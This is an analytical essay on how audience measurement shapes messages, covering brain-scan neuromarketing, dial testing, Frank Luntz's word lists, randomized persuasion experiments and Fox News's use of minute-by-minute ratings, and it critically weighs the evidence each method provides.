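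Brain research has come closer to predicting individual choices, mostly by having people choose inside the scanner. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used scans of people deciding whether to fund a project or watch a video. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps combine the considerations in a decision, predicted each person's choices from trial to trial, but not which projects or videos a larger group would choose. They explain this by suggesting that the region takes in personal circumstances and memories, which affect each person's choices but cancel out across a group.

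So a signal can predict one kind of choice about an item well and be useless for predicting another. *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies* (2015) therefore tests EEG recordings separately against viewers' own preferences and the films' commercial success. In both cases, it measures what the recordings add to predictions based on stated preferences.

### Pilots that tested badly

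Television networks have used audience tests for decades to decide which pilots become series, and the most famous results are wrong predictions. NBC's research report on the 1989 pilot of *Seinfeld* rated its performance "weak", but the series later became the most-watched programme on American television. The report relied largely on opinions viewers gave after watching, so it is evidence about pilot testing in general more than about dials.

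Stories like this show that a test can miss a hit, but not how often. Suppose a network tests 100 pilots, of which 10 would become hits if broadcast. The test gives high scores to 8 of the 10 hits and to 18 of the 90 others. A high-scoring pilot then has a 31% chance of being a hit, and a low-scoring one has a chance of less than 3%. Such a test would be useful to any network, even though it gives two future hits low scores. If the network broadcast those two anyway, people would tell their stories for decades, but nobody would tell stories about the 72 other low-scoring pilots, which would not have become hits.

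Broadcast records can make pilot tests look either less or more accurate than they are. Networks shelve most low scorers, so nobody learns how many of them would have succeeded. The programmes that are broadcast have a narrower range of scores, which weakens the correlation between score and success and makes the test look less accurate. But a network may also give its high scorers better time slots and more publicity. That would make the test look more accurate, because the score would be helping to cause the success it was supposed to predict. To measure the accuracy of pilot tests properly, a network would have to broadcast some low-scoring pilots chosen at random and promote them like the rest, which would be expensive.

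### Brain scans against questionnaires

Proponents of neuromarketing sell it on the grounds that people can't or won't report their reactions accurately. *Individual EEG measures of attention, memory, and motivation* describes brain-based techniques as less susceptible to self-report biases and therefore more accurate and direct. Whether they are more accurate depends on how well they predict an outcome. A buyer also needs to know how much they improve on predictions from a questionnaire alone, since a questionnaire costs far less than a scanner.

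In an influential early study, *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (2012), Falk, Berkman and Lieberman scanned heavy smokers with fMRI as they watched advertisements from three anti-smoking campaigns, each of which urged viewers to call a quitline. The 31 smokers all strongly wanted to quit, and they also rated the advertisements' effectiveness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Small “Neural Focus Groups” Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success*. The researchers measured each campaign's success by the change in quitline calls from the month before it began to the month after. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex predicted that change, but the smokers' own judgements did not.

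The study's strengths are that it measured behaviour, in the form of calls to a quitline, and that the researchers had a reason to look at that region, because earlier work had linked it to individuals changing their behaviour. But it compared only three campaigns, and testing 31 smokers doesn't make up for that. Three campaigns can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would be right one time in six. The campaigns also ran in different media markets, where other factors may have affected the number of calls.

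Dmochowski and colleagues tested more items, recording EEG from 12 people as they watched 20 Super Bowl advertisements. They measured how similar the viewers' brain responses were to one another. The idea is that a gripping advertisement produces the same sequence of responses in everyone, while people watching a dull one drift off separately. This similarity correlated at 0.81 with ratings from a large online audience, but at only 0.51 with the 12 viewers' own ratings. The researchers present this as their surprising result.

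For anybody deciding whether to buy an EEG test, the more important comparison is with the 12 viewers' own ratings, which correlated with the large audience's at 0.77. The EEG result was 0.81, and with only 20 advertisements the difference is negligible. The EEG correlation was 0.90 for the ten advertisements from 2012 and 0.73 for the ten from 2013, where the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to 0.95. When the researchers used fMRI to scan another 14 people watching the same 20 advertisements, the similarity of their brain responses didn't significantly predict anybody's ratings.

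The same researchers recorded EEG from 16 people watching the first episode of *The Walking Dead*. The similarity between the viewers' EEGs correlated at 0.40 with the original audience's rate of tweets about each of 190 scenes, and at 0.60 with the size of the television audience each minute. These outcomes are closer to behaviour than a rating is, but they don't show approval. The researchers point out that the tweets included both favourable and unfavourable ones.

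| What the study tried to predict | Variation explained by viewers' own answers or choices | Variation explained by brain signals | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large audience's ratings of 20 Super Bowl advertisements | 59% | 66% | Dmochowski and colleagues |
| Which projects 2,956 internet users would fund | 10% | 25% | Genevsky and colleagues |
| Which videos 992 internet users would watch | 0.5% | 22% | Genevsky and colleagues |

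The scanner's advantage is much larger in the lower two rows. The data for those rows came from earlier experiments in which 37 people considered crowdfunding projects and 40 considered videos. Tong and colleagues had collected the video scans for a 2020 study that used brain activity at the start of a video to forecast how much people watched it on YouTube. In the 2025 analysis, the useful signal came from the nucleus accumbens, a brain structure that responds to expected rewards. Adding the volunteers' choices to the brain data raised the explained variation from 25% to 31% for projects and from 22% to 23% for videos.

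Part of that advantage came from who the volunteers were. Genevsky and colleagues repeated the analysis on the quarter of internet users most like the volunteers in demographics such as age and sex. For this group, the volunteers' funding choices explained 19% of the variation, almost as much as the brain data's 21%, and the two together explained 36%. For the least similar quarter, choices explained 8% and brain data explained 23%. A company could therefore get some of the benefit of a scanner by recruiting a more representative panel. That wouldn't have helped with the videos, where the volunteers' choices explained less than 1% of the variation even for the people most like them.

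It is also unclear how well either forecast would predict behavior in a real market. The internet users' preferences correlated at only 0.12 with funding of the projects in the original study and at 0.24 with viewing of the videos, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that differences in samples, design and timing explain this. They may be right, but a forecast that predicts an internet panel's preferences still can't be assumed to predict sales.

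*Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (2015) compared how well several techniques predicted advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. fMRI explained the most variation beyond what traditional measures did, and activity in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, was the strongest single predictor. The agreement with Genevsky and colleagues on this region is encouraging because the two studies predicted quite different outcomes.

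Studies differ on which signal predicts best, and even on whether a stronger reaction predicts a better result. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* (2026) tested viewers of business pitches. Average frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference in rhythm between the left and right front of the scalp, correlated at 0.66 with the money raised, while viewers' own predictions correlated at 0.46. The similarity between viewers' brain responses, which did well on the Super Bowl advertisements, correlated at only 0.13. The reported significance levels imply about 14 pitches, too few to distinguish 0.66 from 0.46 with any confidence. In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* (2020), brain patterns associated with negative emotion and vividness went with fewer clicks on anti-smoking banners, so a health campaign that assumed stronger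 reactions were better would have picked less effective banners.

One explanation is that different tasks engage different parts of the brain. Another is chance. If a laboratory tries ten unrelated and useless signals, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will correlate significantly with the outcome at the 5% level. Choosing the signal in advance, as Falk and colleagues did, reduces this risk, as does testing the formula on items that weren't used to fit it. *Spatiotemporal consistency of neural responses to repeatedly presented video stimuli* (2023) used such a test. It measured how consistently viewers' brains responded when they saw a commercial again, combined two groups who watched different commercials, and predicted the outcome for each commercial from a model fitted to the others. Its predictions held up well, which is better evidence than a correlation calculated after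 the fact.

The largest test so far is *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025), by Christin Scholz and colleagues. They reprocessed the raw data from 16 fMRI experiments, with 572 participants and 739 messages, and analyzed every experiment the same way. Activity in brain regions involved in reward and in thinking about other people was associated with more effective messages, both for the people in the scanner and for larger groups outside it. Brain activity also provided information about the larger groups' responses that the participants' own reports did not.

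*Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication* (Dolan, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate of a small effect, a Cohen's *d* of about 0.22 for larger groups. That is roughly a correlation of 0.11, or 1% of the variation, and at that level choosing the higher-scoring of two messages would be right about 54% of the time. The pooled data mix videos with text and purchases with donations, which probably dilutes the effect, and the researchers say its size varies by domain. Brain measures tailored to one kind of message may do better. But the 16 experiments were the co-authors' own, so this isn't an independent replication, and the effect is much smaller than the correlations reported in small studies. Brain data probably do contain information that questionnaires miss, but an advertiser choosing a single campaign will seldom notice the difference.

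### Liking a message and being persuaded by it

A political campaign needs to know whether a message changes anyone's vote, which dials don't measure directly. Suppose that in a room of 40 people, 15 firm supporters love an attack line and turn their dials up from 60 to 90, while nobody else adjusts theirs. The average rises by about 11 points, but the campaign gains no votes because those 15 were already voting for the candidate. Consultants who recruit only undecided voters avoid this problem, but an undecided voter can also enjoy a line without being persuaded by it.

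A randomized message test is essentially an A/B test of persuasion. One randomly chosen group watches an advertisement, the other watches something unrelated, and the tester then asks everyone how they intend to vote. Participants don't have to say whether they liked the advertisement or guess whether it influenced them.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments, which American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on 617 advertisements with more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the testing company's complete archive, so they avoided the bias in pilot stories and much of neuromarketing, where people mainly hear about the striking results. They found that the advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited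 use in predicting which ones would work, and what worked in one context often didn't in another.

Professional judgement doesn't make up for what a reaction curve fails to predict. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political professionals and ordinary people to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, which the researchers had also tested in randomized experiments. Both groups did barely better than chance, and experienced practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Dial testing depends on a practitioner looking at the curve and deciding what to change. If the practitioner can't tell which message persuades, that information has to come from the curve, or the decision is made without it.

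Dial readings might still help predict persuasion, since the practitioners in that experiment had none to work from. To find out, researchers would have to dial-test a large set of advertisements with one group, measure persuasion in a randomized test with another, and correlate the two. Until somebody does, the case for using dials to choose persuasive messages rests mainly on consultants' experience, and Broockman and Kalla's results give reason to doubt that consultants learn from experience which messages persuade. Campaigns rarely find out which of their messages moved votes, so a consultant can be wrong for years without knowing it.

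Randomized tests have limits too. Respondents usually answer soon after watching, and their stated intention is only a proxy for their vote. A campaign also needs about 9,800 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in support between two advertisements. It can afford to compare finished advertisements this way, but not to test every sentence of a speech. A room of 40 people with dials costs much less and gives a reading every second, which helps explain why campaigns still use dials.

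Dan Schill and Rita Kirk, the communication researchers who persuaded CNN to try dials in its debate coverage, defend the method. Mitchell quotes their argument that critics mistake a dial group for an opinion poll, when it was never meant to estimate what a larger population thinks. They add that a large body of research has found the method reliable and valid, and that critics should abandon the idea that it is inherently unsound.

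They are right about the last point. The peak-end studies show that moment-by-moment readings track something real about an audience's experience, and an editing tool can be useful without being a poll. But the supporting research is weaker than they suggest. Mitchell checked part of their list of 11 works and found that Baggaley, whom they cite for the method's reliability and validity, had written that both were "open to question". Schwerin's 1940 study, also on the list, described its results as encouraging but not conclusive because the sample was so small.

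If a dial group, unlike a poll, can't estimate what the electorate thinks of a speech today, it also can't forecast how the speech will affect votes without further evidence. A campaign can reasonably use the curve to find a confusing sentence or an irritating shot in an advertisement. To learn whether the corrected advertisement wins votes, the campaign needs to compare people who saw it with people who didn't.

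## How consultants rewrite messages to raise the curve

Reaction curves can identify confusing sentences, but political consultants also use them to choose the words that a candidate or a whole party will repeat for years. They test a draft on the voters they want to win over, rewrite the passages where the curve dips, test again, and give speakers the phrases that score best.

### One round of testing

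The consultant first chooses whose reactions to measure. For Donald Trump's 2018 State of the Union address, Democratic pollsters recruited 108 voters from groups their party hoped to mobilise: 30 African Americans, 28 Latinos, 21 white millennials and 29 white unmarried women. The pollsters also surveyed them before and after the speech. Democracy Corps' *SOTU 2018 Dials Memo* (2018) cautions that the results were "not statistically projectable" onto a larger population. With 29 people and the 20-point spread used earlier, the line for white unmarried women has a margin of error of about ±7 points.

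Corporate clients buy the same service. PBS filmed Frank Luntz, the Republican consultant who promoted the phrase "death tax", running a session for Florida Power & Light, an electricity company that wanted public support for a change in environmental regulation. Luntz was looking for words to sell the change. He read out phrases and counted raised hands. "21st-century technology" got four and "integrity" got eleven. Then the participants turned dials from 0 to 100 during a speech by a company executive. Luntz told them to show both whether they agreed and whether they believed what they heard. A single dial can't show both, so a person who liked a promise but doubted that the company would keep it had no correct setting.

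Luntz watched a red line for Republicans and a green one for Democrats, hoping they would rise together. The readings rose when the executive mentioned changing fuels, and reached the mid to upper 70s when he mentioned phasing out older plants. On the spot, Luntz thought of replacing an analogy about cars with a comparison to breathing, with good air going in and bad air going out. Nobody in the room had reacted to that comparison, because he invented it after seeing the curve. To learn whether it worked better than the car analogy, he would have had to test it on people who hadn't heard the original speech. But he left the session ready to give the company its new language the following Monday.

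When consultants look for moments that please both parties, it affects which phrases they keep. Suppose "stricter limits on old plants" scores 85 with Democrats and 45 with Republicans, while "phasing out older plants" scores 72 with both. The second phrase has the higher average, 72 against 65, but it leaves out who will set the pace. Over many rounds, choices like this could shift a message towards wording that nobody minds because it commits the speaker to very little.

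Cutting has a similar effect. *State Of The Union Special Report* (Cousens, Toufanian and Boudreau, 2026) describes a dial group of independents and loosely attached partisans around Phoenix who watched Trump's address in February 2026. Their dials peaked during personal and patriotic stories about real people. The sharpest dips came when Trump mentioned his tariffs, claimed that Americans were tired of winning and remarked that his second term should have been his third. A speechwriter who followed that curve would give more time to the stories and less to the tariffs, while the tariffs themselves stayed the same.

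### PulseLines and the "safe" speech

The curve from a State of the Union address can only guide later speeches, because nobody can recut the address once the president has delivered it. Richard Wirthlin, an economist turned pollster, set up a way for Ronald Reagan to use audience reactions like this. He worked for Reagan from 1968, when Reagan was governor of California, until the end of his presidency in January 1989. The Hoover Institution's *Richard Wirthlin papers*, a guide to 248 boxes of his files, describes his work in the White House years as the most comprehensive programme of opinion research that any president had undertaken. After a survey, Wirthlin's firm sent out "flash results", a few charts with a quick reading of them, before it finished the full analysis.

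Porchlight Books dates the dial testing of State of the Union addresses to Reagan. With Wirthlin's PulseLines, a speechwriter could take a high-scoring sentence from one speech and use it in the next. *The invention of ‘quantifiably safe Rhetoric’* examines PulseLines and PINS, Wirthlin's Political Information System, together and argues that how presidents listen to voters matters as much as how they speak to them. It also argues that presidents since at least Reagan have used polls to build a "quantifiably safe rhetoric".

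A line that tests as safe is safe for the speaker. It can score well because it states a popular position clearly or because it contains nothing to object to, and a speechwriter who only wants to avoid trouble has no reason to care which. An unwelcome warning about a problem voters haven't yet noticed would probably look unsafe on its first test, even if they would later be glad they heard it.

No one knows how much PulseLines helped Reagan. He was a practised speaker long before Wirthlin began dial testing, and no one broadcast an untested version of the same address to a similar national audience for comparison. Improvements that pollsters measure on the night of a speech may also fade. Democracy Corps wrote in 2018 that earlier gains for Trump had not led to broader, lasting national gains, and it expected the same of that year's weak improvements.

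### Luntz's lists of words

Luntz tested political language and also organised its distribution. In *Words That Work*, he writes that since 1994 he has advised almost every Republican in Congress on language, individually or in groups. He doesn't claim to have invented much of the language himself. In Fresh Air's *Frank Luntz Explains Words That Work*, he calls himself "the Johnny Appleseed of language", after the American folk hero who planted apple trees across the frontier, because he finds phrases that already work for other people and spreads them. He used tests to choose among phrases that politicians supplied, then circulated the chosen ones in memos.

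The best-known memo is The Luntz Research Companies' 170-page *A New American Lexicon* (2005), which opponents posted online without permission under the mocking title *The Frank Luntz Rethug Playbook*. It ends with 14 terms that Republicans should never use, each with a replacement. "Drilling for oil" becomes "exploring for energy". "Tax reform" becomes "tax simplification", because a third of the public feared that reform would raise their own taxes. Luntz offered no synonym for "outsourcing" and told speakers to talk about taxation, regulation, litigation, innovation and education instead, a list he expected people to remember because it rhymes. He had first written the section on the 14 terms for congressional spouses, whom he appointed "the language police".

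Luntz told Republicans to say "climate change" instead of "global warming", and PBS later broadcast a clip of Senator James Inhofe starting to say "global warming" and correcting himself halfway through. The clip is good evidence that politicians took up Luntz's wording. Finding out whether new names changed voters' minds required asking comparable groups about the same thing under different names.

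| Change of wording | What people were asked | Old wording | New wording | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Estate tax" or "inheritance tax" to "death tax" | Is it unfair? | 68% yes | 78% yes | The Luntz Research Companies |
| "Estate tax" to "death tax" | Should it go? | 72% yes | 75% yes | Good Authority |
| "Privatize" to "personalize" Social Security | Do you want this? | One third yes | Two thirds yes | The Luntz Research Companies |
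| "Liberal" to "progressive" | Would you vote for one over a Republican? | Loses by 15 points | Wins by 2 points | Luntz |

The second row comes from the 2002 National Election Studies, an academic survey that randomly assigned people to one name or the other, according to Good Authority's *Public Relations and the Death Tax*. Its 75 per cent for the new name matches the figure Luntz gave PBS. But 72 per cent wanted to repeal the tax under its old name, so Luntz was wrong that the public had been willing to keep it. His own memo also shows majority support for repeal, with 64 per cent in favour of eliminating "the federal estate tax" before hearing any arguments.

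Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Framing Massively Overrated* (2014) points out that the three-point difference was not statistically significant. If about 750 people heard each name, the 95% interval for the effect runs from roughly −1.5 to +7.5 points, which allows for a modest effect but not the transformation that Luntz described. The survey may also have weakened the name's influence by describing the tax. According to The American Prospect's *Unenlightened Self-Interest* (2004), its questions concerned "doing away with the tax on large inheritances". A name might have more influence in a slogan. HuffPost's *Death and Taxes* reports a later poll of more than a thousand Americans, whose organisers found that calling it the death tax significantly changed opinions.

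Americans had also opposed taxes on inheritance for decades before the conservative groups of the 1990s supposedly talked them into it, according to *Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal* (Krupnikov, Levine and Lupia, 2006). The choice of question seems to have mattered more than the choice of name. *Public Opinion and the Push to Repeal the Estate Tax* (Birney, Graetz and Shapiro, 2006) reports that repeal appeared to have overwhelming support when pollsters presented it as a matter of fairness, but that majorities preferred to reform the tax when pollsters presented it as a matter of priorities. Campaigners used such polling strategically in the debate over the law, so part of their effect may have been to show members of Congress, who voted in 2001 to phase out the tax, how safe the vote would be.

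The other two rows show much larger effects, but Luntz is the only source for them. A 17-point swing between "liberal" and "progressive" could be real, since people judging an imaginary candidate have only the label to go on. In an actual election they would also have a name, a party and a record. The change from "privatize" to "personalize" was tried in a real political campaign in 2005, when George W. Bush promoted personal accounts within Social Security, the state pension system. Congress never voted on his plan. The word may still have had some effect, but the defeat shows that doubling a policy's support in a poll may not be enough to pass it.

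### What the sellers promised

Luntz's company made a larger claim for its dials than any of these figures support. In promotional material quoted by Mitchell, the company said that other methods "provide information", while its instant response "guarantees perfection". Nobody could test that guarantee, because it doesn't specify what would be perfect. If it means that a high-scoring phrase will win votes, the studies of persuasion already described don't support it. Luntz's own profession has also issued a finding against him over his polling claims.

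In his PBS interview, Luntz compared the dials to an X-ray of the listener's head and said that they avoid the bias of a focus group because people react silently and anonymously. The second claim is partly right, since one loud participant can't sway the others while everybody is quiet. But participants in the electricity session had also voted on words by raising their hands in front of each other.

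A bigger sample doesn't stop a seller from claiming too much. *Corporate and Political Messaging Lessons from President Trump's Speech*, by the dial company Dialsmith, draws five lessons for business from the reactions of 1,000 registered voters to six one-minute clips. One lesson is that people respond better to a new messenger, but Trump spoke in every clip, so the test could not compare messengers. Another is to avoid blaming others, because approval fell when Trump blamed the Biden administration. Those voters may have disliked that accusation without minding blame in general. The survey's 3.1-point margin of error covers only the sampling of voters, and six clips of one politician are a tiny sample of the ways to give a speech.

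Campaigns have bought neuromarketing too. The New York Times reported in November 2015 that a congressional candidate's digital billboard in the lobby of a Mexico City office building contained a camera. Software classified the expressions of people walking past, and the campaign could use the results to change the pictures or the words. Unlike people using dials in a test session, the people in the lobby probably didn't know they were being tested. The newspaper also reported that Enrique Peña Nieto's presidential campaign had measured voters' brain waves, heart rates, skin responses and faces in 2012. Peña Nieto won, but his victory isn't evidence that the sensors helped, because there was no comparable campaign without them.

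### Listening or manipulation

Luntz's defence is that he listens to voters and helps his clients speak plainly. Some of his replacements are clearer. He was surely right that "tort reform" means nothing to most Americans and that they understand "lawsuit". But he recommended "lawsuit abuse reform", which replaces the unfamiliar word and also implies that the lawsuits are abusive. "Lawsuit reform" would have been just as clear. Clarity doesn't fully explain "death tax" either. Luntz told PBS that nobody really knows what an estate is, which is a reason to avoid "estate tax", but in his memo he also rules out "inheritance tax", even though people know what an inheritance is.

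The objection to renaming a policy is that it changes the public's view without changing the policy. Luntz explained in the memo that "privatizing" Social Security did badly because the word suggests a profit motive, and winners and losers. Accounts invested in the stock market would have had winners and losers, so people who disliked the old word had understood something true about the plan that the new word made easier to miss.

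Listening can also mean letting people's reactions change what you do. Florida Power & Light had settled its policy before the session began, and Luntz said of his breakthrough that evening, "It's not substance; it's language." The participants influenced how the company would describe its plan but not the plan itself. The estate tax better supports the claim that consultants listen. Most of the public already wanted to repeal it, so politicians who promised repeal were giving people what they asked for, whatever they called the tax.

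Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher and critic of mass culture, made a more sweeping objection when the method was new. He studied music broadcasting for Lazarsfeld's radio project from 1938 to 1941 and came to detest the Program Analyzer. In a passage quoted by Mitchell, he wrote that the interest behind such research is in administrative technique, in "how to manipulate the masses". He was describing market research that helps a company sell to as many people as possible, but he was almost as critical of what Lazarsfeld called benevolent research, which might ask how to bring good music to more listeners. He compared the result to ready-mixed pancakes, because listeners stop thinking about the music and judge its quality by how much they like the flavour.

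Adorno's remark about flavour holds up as an early description of the proxy problem, which Baggaley's educational films later illustrated. The charge of manipulation is too broad, because it would also apply to a health service that tests a leaflet to find the sentence patients misread. But Adorno was right that the audience doesn't choose the questions. Someone listening to a speech about regulation can turn the dial down but can't use it to ask for a different regulation.

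One script in Luntz's memo does meet the definition of manipulation used here, because it deceives people. He advised speakers to list "every tax that every American has to face", from the sales tax on the morning's coffee to the death tax. But only about 2 per cent of the people who died in 2001 left estates that owed the tax, according to the Tax Policy Center's *I was framed!*. Speakers who follow the script therefore falsely tell nearly all their listeners that they will face the tax, and manipulate anyone persuaded by that claim. The name "death tax" is a weaker case. It also wrongly suggests that everyone faces the tax, but it barely changed opinion in the randomised survey, and many opponents of the tax had reasons that didn't depend on this mistake. By Luntz's figures, only 38 per cent of Americans expected to inherit anything, yet 85 per cent wanted to reduce or abolish the tax.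 Birney and colleagues likewise attribute the support for repeal to both mistaken self-interest and sincere beliefs about fairness.

The electricity company's best line, about phasing out older plants, is harder to classify because that depends on the company's plans, which the curve doesn't show. If the new regulation would lead the company to close those plants, the line gives voters a good reason to support the regulation, and the dials helped to find that reason. If the company was going to close them anyway, the line would mislead people about what the regulation would achieve.

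### What held the method back

Technology and cost limited how far consultants could push this process. Dial groups were small because a consultant had to find the members, pay them and seat them in a room with special equipment. A new round took days to arrange, and campaigns saved the method for important speeches and advertisements. Most of these limits were not introduced to protect voters, and they have been weakening. Dialsmith tested its 1,000 voters online in three days, and Mercury Analytics offers results on several videos within a day.

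Consultants gave everyone the same message partly because broadcasting made that cheap and anything else expensive, but Luntz also wanted uniformity. He told PBS that a speaker must repeat a line until he is sick of it, because only then will the audience be hearing it for the first time. Uniformity also let his opponents follow what he was doing, which he can't have wanted. Luntz recounts that after the 2005 memo leaked, one website began a "Luntz Watch", and an environmental group set up another, LuntzSpeak, to track his wording on energy and the environment. If every voter had received different words, critics would have had far more trouble finding the pattern.

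The speech also had a human editor only because no machine could write it, but that editor could choose whether to refuse a line that tested well. Luntz complained to PBS that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still said "privatization" although he had shown that the word frightened older voters. Cato's staff thought that "personalize" undersold the idea. Luntz called people like them undisciplined and said they would rather lose in their own words than win in sensible ones. The staff may have been right to refuse, but they also had less to lose than a candidate would, because a think tank doesn't stand for election.

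Editors who refuse a pollster's wording aren't always protecting the public. When Republicans drew up their Contract with America, a list of promises for the 1994 congressional elections, Luntz had the most trouble keeping in a sentence that invited voters to throw them out if they broke it. He insisted, and the sentence stayed. It made politicians more accountable, and the people who resisted it would have been more comfortable without it.

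Other voluntary limits were promises. Besides ruling out lies, Luntz said he would work only for clients he believed in. Soon after the newspaper report appeared, Peña Nieto's party announced that it would stop using neuromarketing. These promises depend on the people who make them, and a campaign that expects its opponent to use every winning line has a strong reason to break them. Also, someone has to see a line before it goes out to be able to refuse it. Cato's staff could turn down "personalize" because Luntz proposed each word to them separately.

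## What continuous audience data did to news, radio and children's television

Broadcasters receive audience figures every day for years, whereas campaigns test a message for only a few weeks before an election. Broadcasters' programmes are therefore a good place to check whether repeated selection on a proxy causes drift. Unlike dial readings, meter data show whether people stayed or left, not whether they approved. The effect of the figures is also hard to isolate, because competition between channels and the aims of owners often pushed programmes in the same direction.

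### Fox News and the minute-by-minutes

American cable newsrooms have usually worked from quarter-hour ratings, which give one figure for each 15-minute block. *How Tucker Carlson Reshaped Fox News* (Confessore, 2022), a New York Times investigation, reports that Fox's evening programmes began to make wider use of more expensive ratings after co-founder Roger Ailes left the network in 2016. Staff called these ratings "minute-by-minutes", and they let producers see viewers arriving and leaving during a segment.

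Tucker Carlson, who took over the 8 p.m. hour in 2017, was among the keenest users of minute-by-minute ratings, according to three former employees. That summer his programme gradually dropped its lighter items, including one in which viewers proposed a single change to fix the country. He gave more and more time to immigration and to demographic change, which he presented as a catastrophe. A former employee who often worked with him said this was because the ratings showed that "the audience eats it up". Carlson's opening monologue also grew, from a few minutes to more than a quarter of the hour by 2020, and two employees said the ratings had shown that viewers liked it. Debates with liberal guests, once a main feature, became rare.

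After the autumn of 2018, managers took the approach into daytime news. Ron Mitchell, the executive in charge of analytics, sat in on story meetings and handed out colour-coded bar charts of each programme's audience, minute by minute. He and a vice president, Tom Lowell, called the project "Moneyball" for television, after a book about a baseball team that picked its players by statistics. Journalists on the daytime programmes noticed that segments with Fox's own reporters consistently did worse at keeping viewers, especially on stories that the audience considered unfavourable to Donald Trump. Segments with guests who leaned left or had independent views did worse too, and Mitchell and Lowell urged programmes not to book Chris Stirewalt, the network's political editor. Stories about immigration kept viewers, and migrant caravans became a regular subject.

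In *How Tucker Carlson Stoked White Fear to Conquer Cable*, Confessore (2022) reports that a Fox spokeswoman rejected his account of the network's strategy. She pointed to its coverage of Joe Biden's inauguration and the war in Ukraine, and said that Fox had doubled its audience, spent more than half its budget on journalism and attracted more Democrats and independents than its competitors. Carlson's senior producer said that the programme's stories went through "a rigorous editorial process". Neither explained how producers used the ratings.

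Most of Confessore's sources were anonymous, many had left the company, and he discloses that he is a contributor to MSNBC, a rival channel. Their accounts still agree closely on what producers looked at and what they changed, but they are weaker evidence that the ratings caused the changes. Carlson's views on immigration had been hardening for years before he got the 8 p.m. hour. Fox's audience in October 2018 was larger than just before the 2016 presidential election, but the caravan coverage coincided with a heated midterm campaign. The ratings also didn't always favour one-sided programmes. In some months, *The Five*, a panel show with four conservatives and one liberal, drew more viewers than Carlson.

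Retention figures also leave out everyone who has already stopped watching. Suppose 600 of a programme's 1,000 viewers prefer immigration stories and 400 prefer reports from the field. The producer follows the majority, and half of the 400 stop watching. The next reading comes from the remaining 800, of whom 75% prefer immigration stories, up from 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. A producer who repeats this for several years will see ever stronger evidence for the original choice. Fox was also attracting new viewers, so its audience didn't simply shrink in this way, but those who came for Carlson's version of the programme would have pushed the readings further in the same direction.

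### What keeps people watching

The best evidence on what such ratings reward comes from two economists, Shakked Noy and Aakaash Rao. In *The Business of the Culture War* (2026), they sorted national television news from 1968 to 2022 and campaign advertisements from 1960 to 2022 into 88 topics. They labelled topics such as jobs and taxes economic, and topics such as crime, immigration, race and gender cultural. They found that cable news emphasised cultural topics, while politicians' advertisements emphasised economic ones.

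To find out whether cultural coverage keeps viewers watching, the researchers used second-by-second records from smart televisions and set-top boxes, which show whether a household's set is on and which channel it is showing. They compared how quickly viewers left after tuning in to a cultural segment and after tuning in to an economic one. Because a programme that covers more economics may also have a more restless audience, they adjusted for what was normal for the same programme in the same quarter-hour, on the same weekday of the same month, and for what was normal across that whole hour of the evening. In effect, they asked whether Sean Hannity's viewers stayed longer than usual on a particular Thursday in June 2019 if they tuned in during a cultural segment.

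Their equation models retention in each segment as the sum of terms β*ₘx*ₜ₋ₘ, plus the controls and an error. *x* is the share of a segment spent on culture minus the share spent on economics, and *m* is how many segments earlier or later it ran. Later segments serve as a check, since viewers can't leave because of a story that hasn't started. The researchers also tested the method on commercial breaks, when viewers are likely to leave, and repeated the main analysis with a more representative set of viewing data and with segments of 5 and 60 minutes.

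Networks lost an average of 2.2% of their viewers when they switched from an entirely cultural segment to an entirely economic one, according to *A very simple explanation for why politics is broken*, an article on the study. That is about a sixth of the loss from cutting to a commercial. The study's controls don't remove every difference between the segments. If producers choose economic stories mainly on evenings when nothing dramatic has happened, some of the 2.2% is due to those particular stories being dull, rather than to viewers' lack of interest in economics.

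Such a small effect can still influence a newsroom that checks its figures every day. Suppose 500 homes in the ratings sample are watching, and about 10% normally leave during a quarter-hour. A 2.2% difference is 11 homes, but the gap between two blocks varies by about 9 or 10 homes by chance, so one evening's chart is nearly useless for comparing the subjects. Over 20 evenings, the chance variation in the average gap shrinks to about 2 homes, and the 11-home difference becomes obvious. A news producer can therefore detect in a month a difference that a consultant could not establish from one dial session.

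The gap is also evidence that cable news did not choose stories only for ratings. A channel trying only to keep its audience would add cultural stories until the next one held viewers no better than an economic one. Noy and Rao point out that a subject usually holds viewers less well as a channel covers it more. Cable channels already favoured cultural stories, and these still held viewers better, so the average difference between the subjects is probably larger than the one they measured. Something kept producers from closing the gap, perhaps the events available to cover or journalists' own sense of what mattered.

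### Viewers from entertainment and viewers from rivals

The channel-by-channel records also show that when a network turned from culture to economics, fewer viewers switched to rival news channels, but more switched to entertainment or turned the television off. Economics was better for taking viewers from a rival, which Noy and Rao call "poaching", while culture was better for attracting people who would otherwise avoid news, which they call "mobilizing".

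This helps explain why politicians and cable channels choose different subjects. If two candidates have 100 votes each, one who persuades a non-voter to turn out for her leads by 101 to 100, while winning over one of her opponent's voters would put her ahead by 101 to 99. The converted voter is worth twice as much to her, but a channel selling advertising gains one viewer whether that person was watching a rival or nothing at all. The study's 2025 abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The business of the culture war* (2025), estimates that giving news channels the politicians' objective would close 40% of the gap between the subjects they cover and those in campaign advertisements, so the other 60% must have other causes.

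Broadcast networks also want large audiences, but they carry only an hour or two of news a day, so their news competes less directly with entertainment than cable news, which runs for 24 hours. Noy and Rao found that the advantage cable channels got from covering culture was largest when little broadcast news was on, which was also when they covered it most. Survey data from the 1990s are consistent with this, since early viewers of Fox News and MSNBC came disproportionately from groups that had watched a lot of entertainment and little news.

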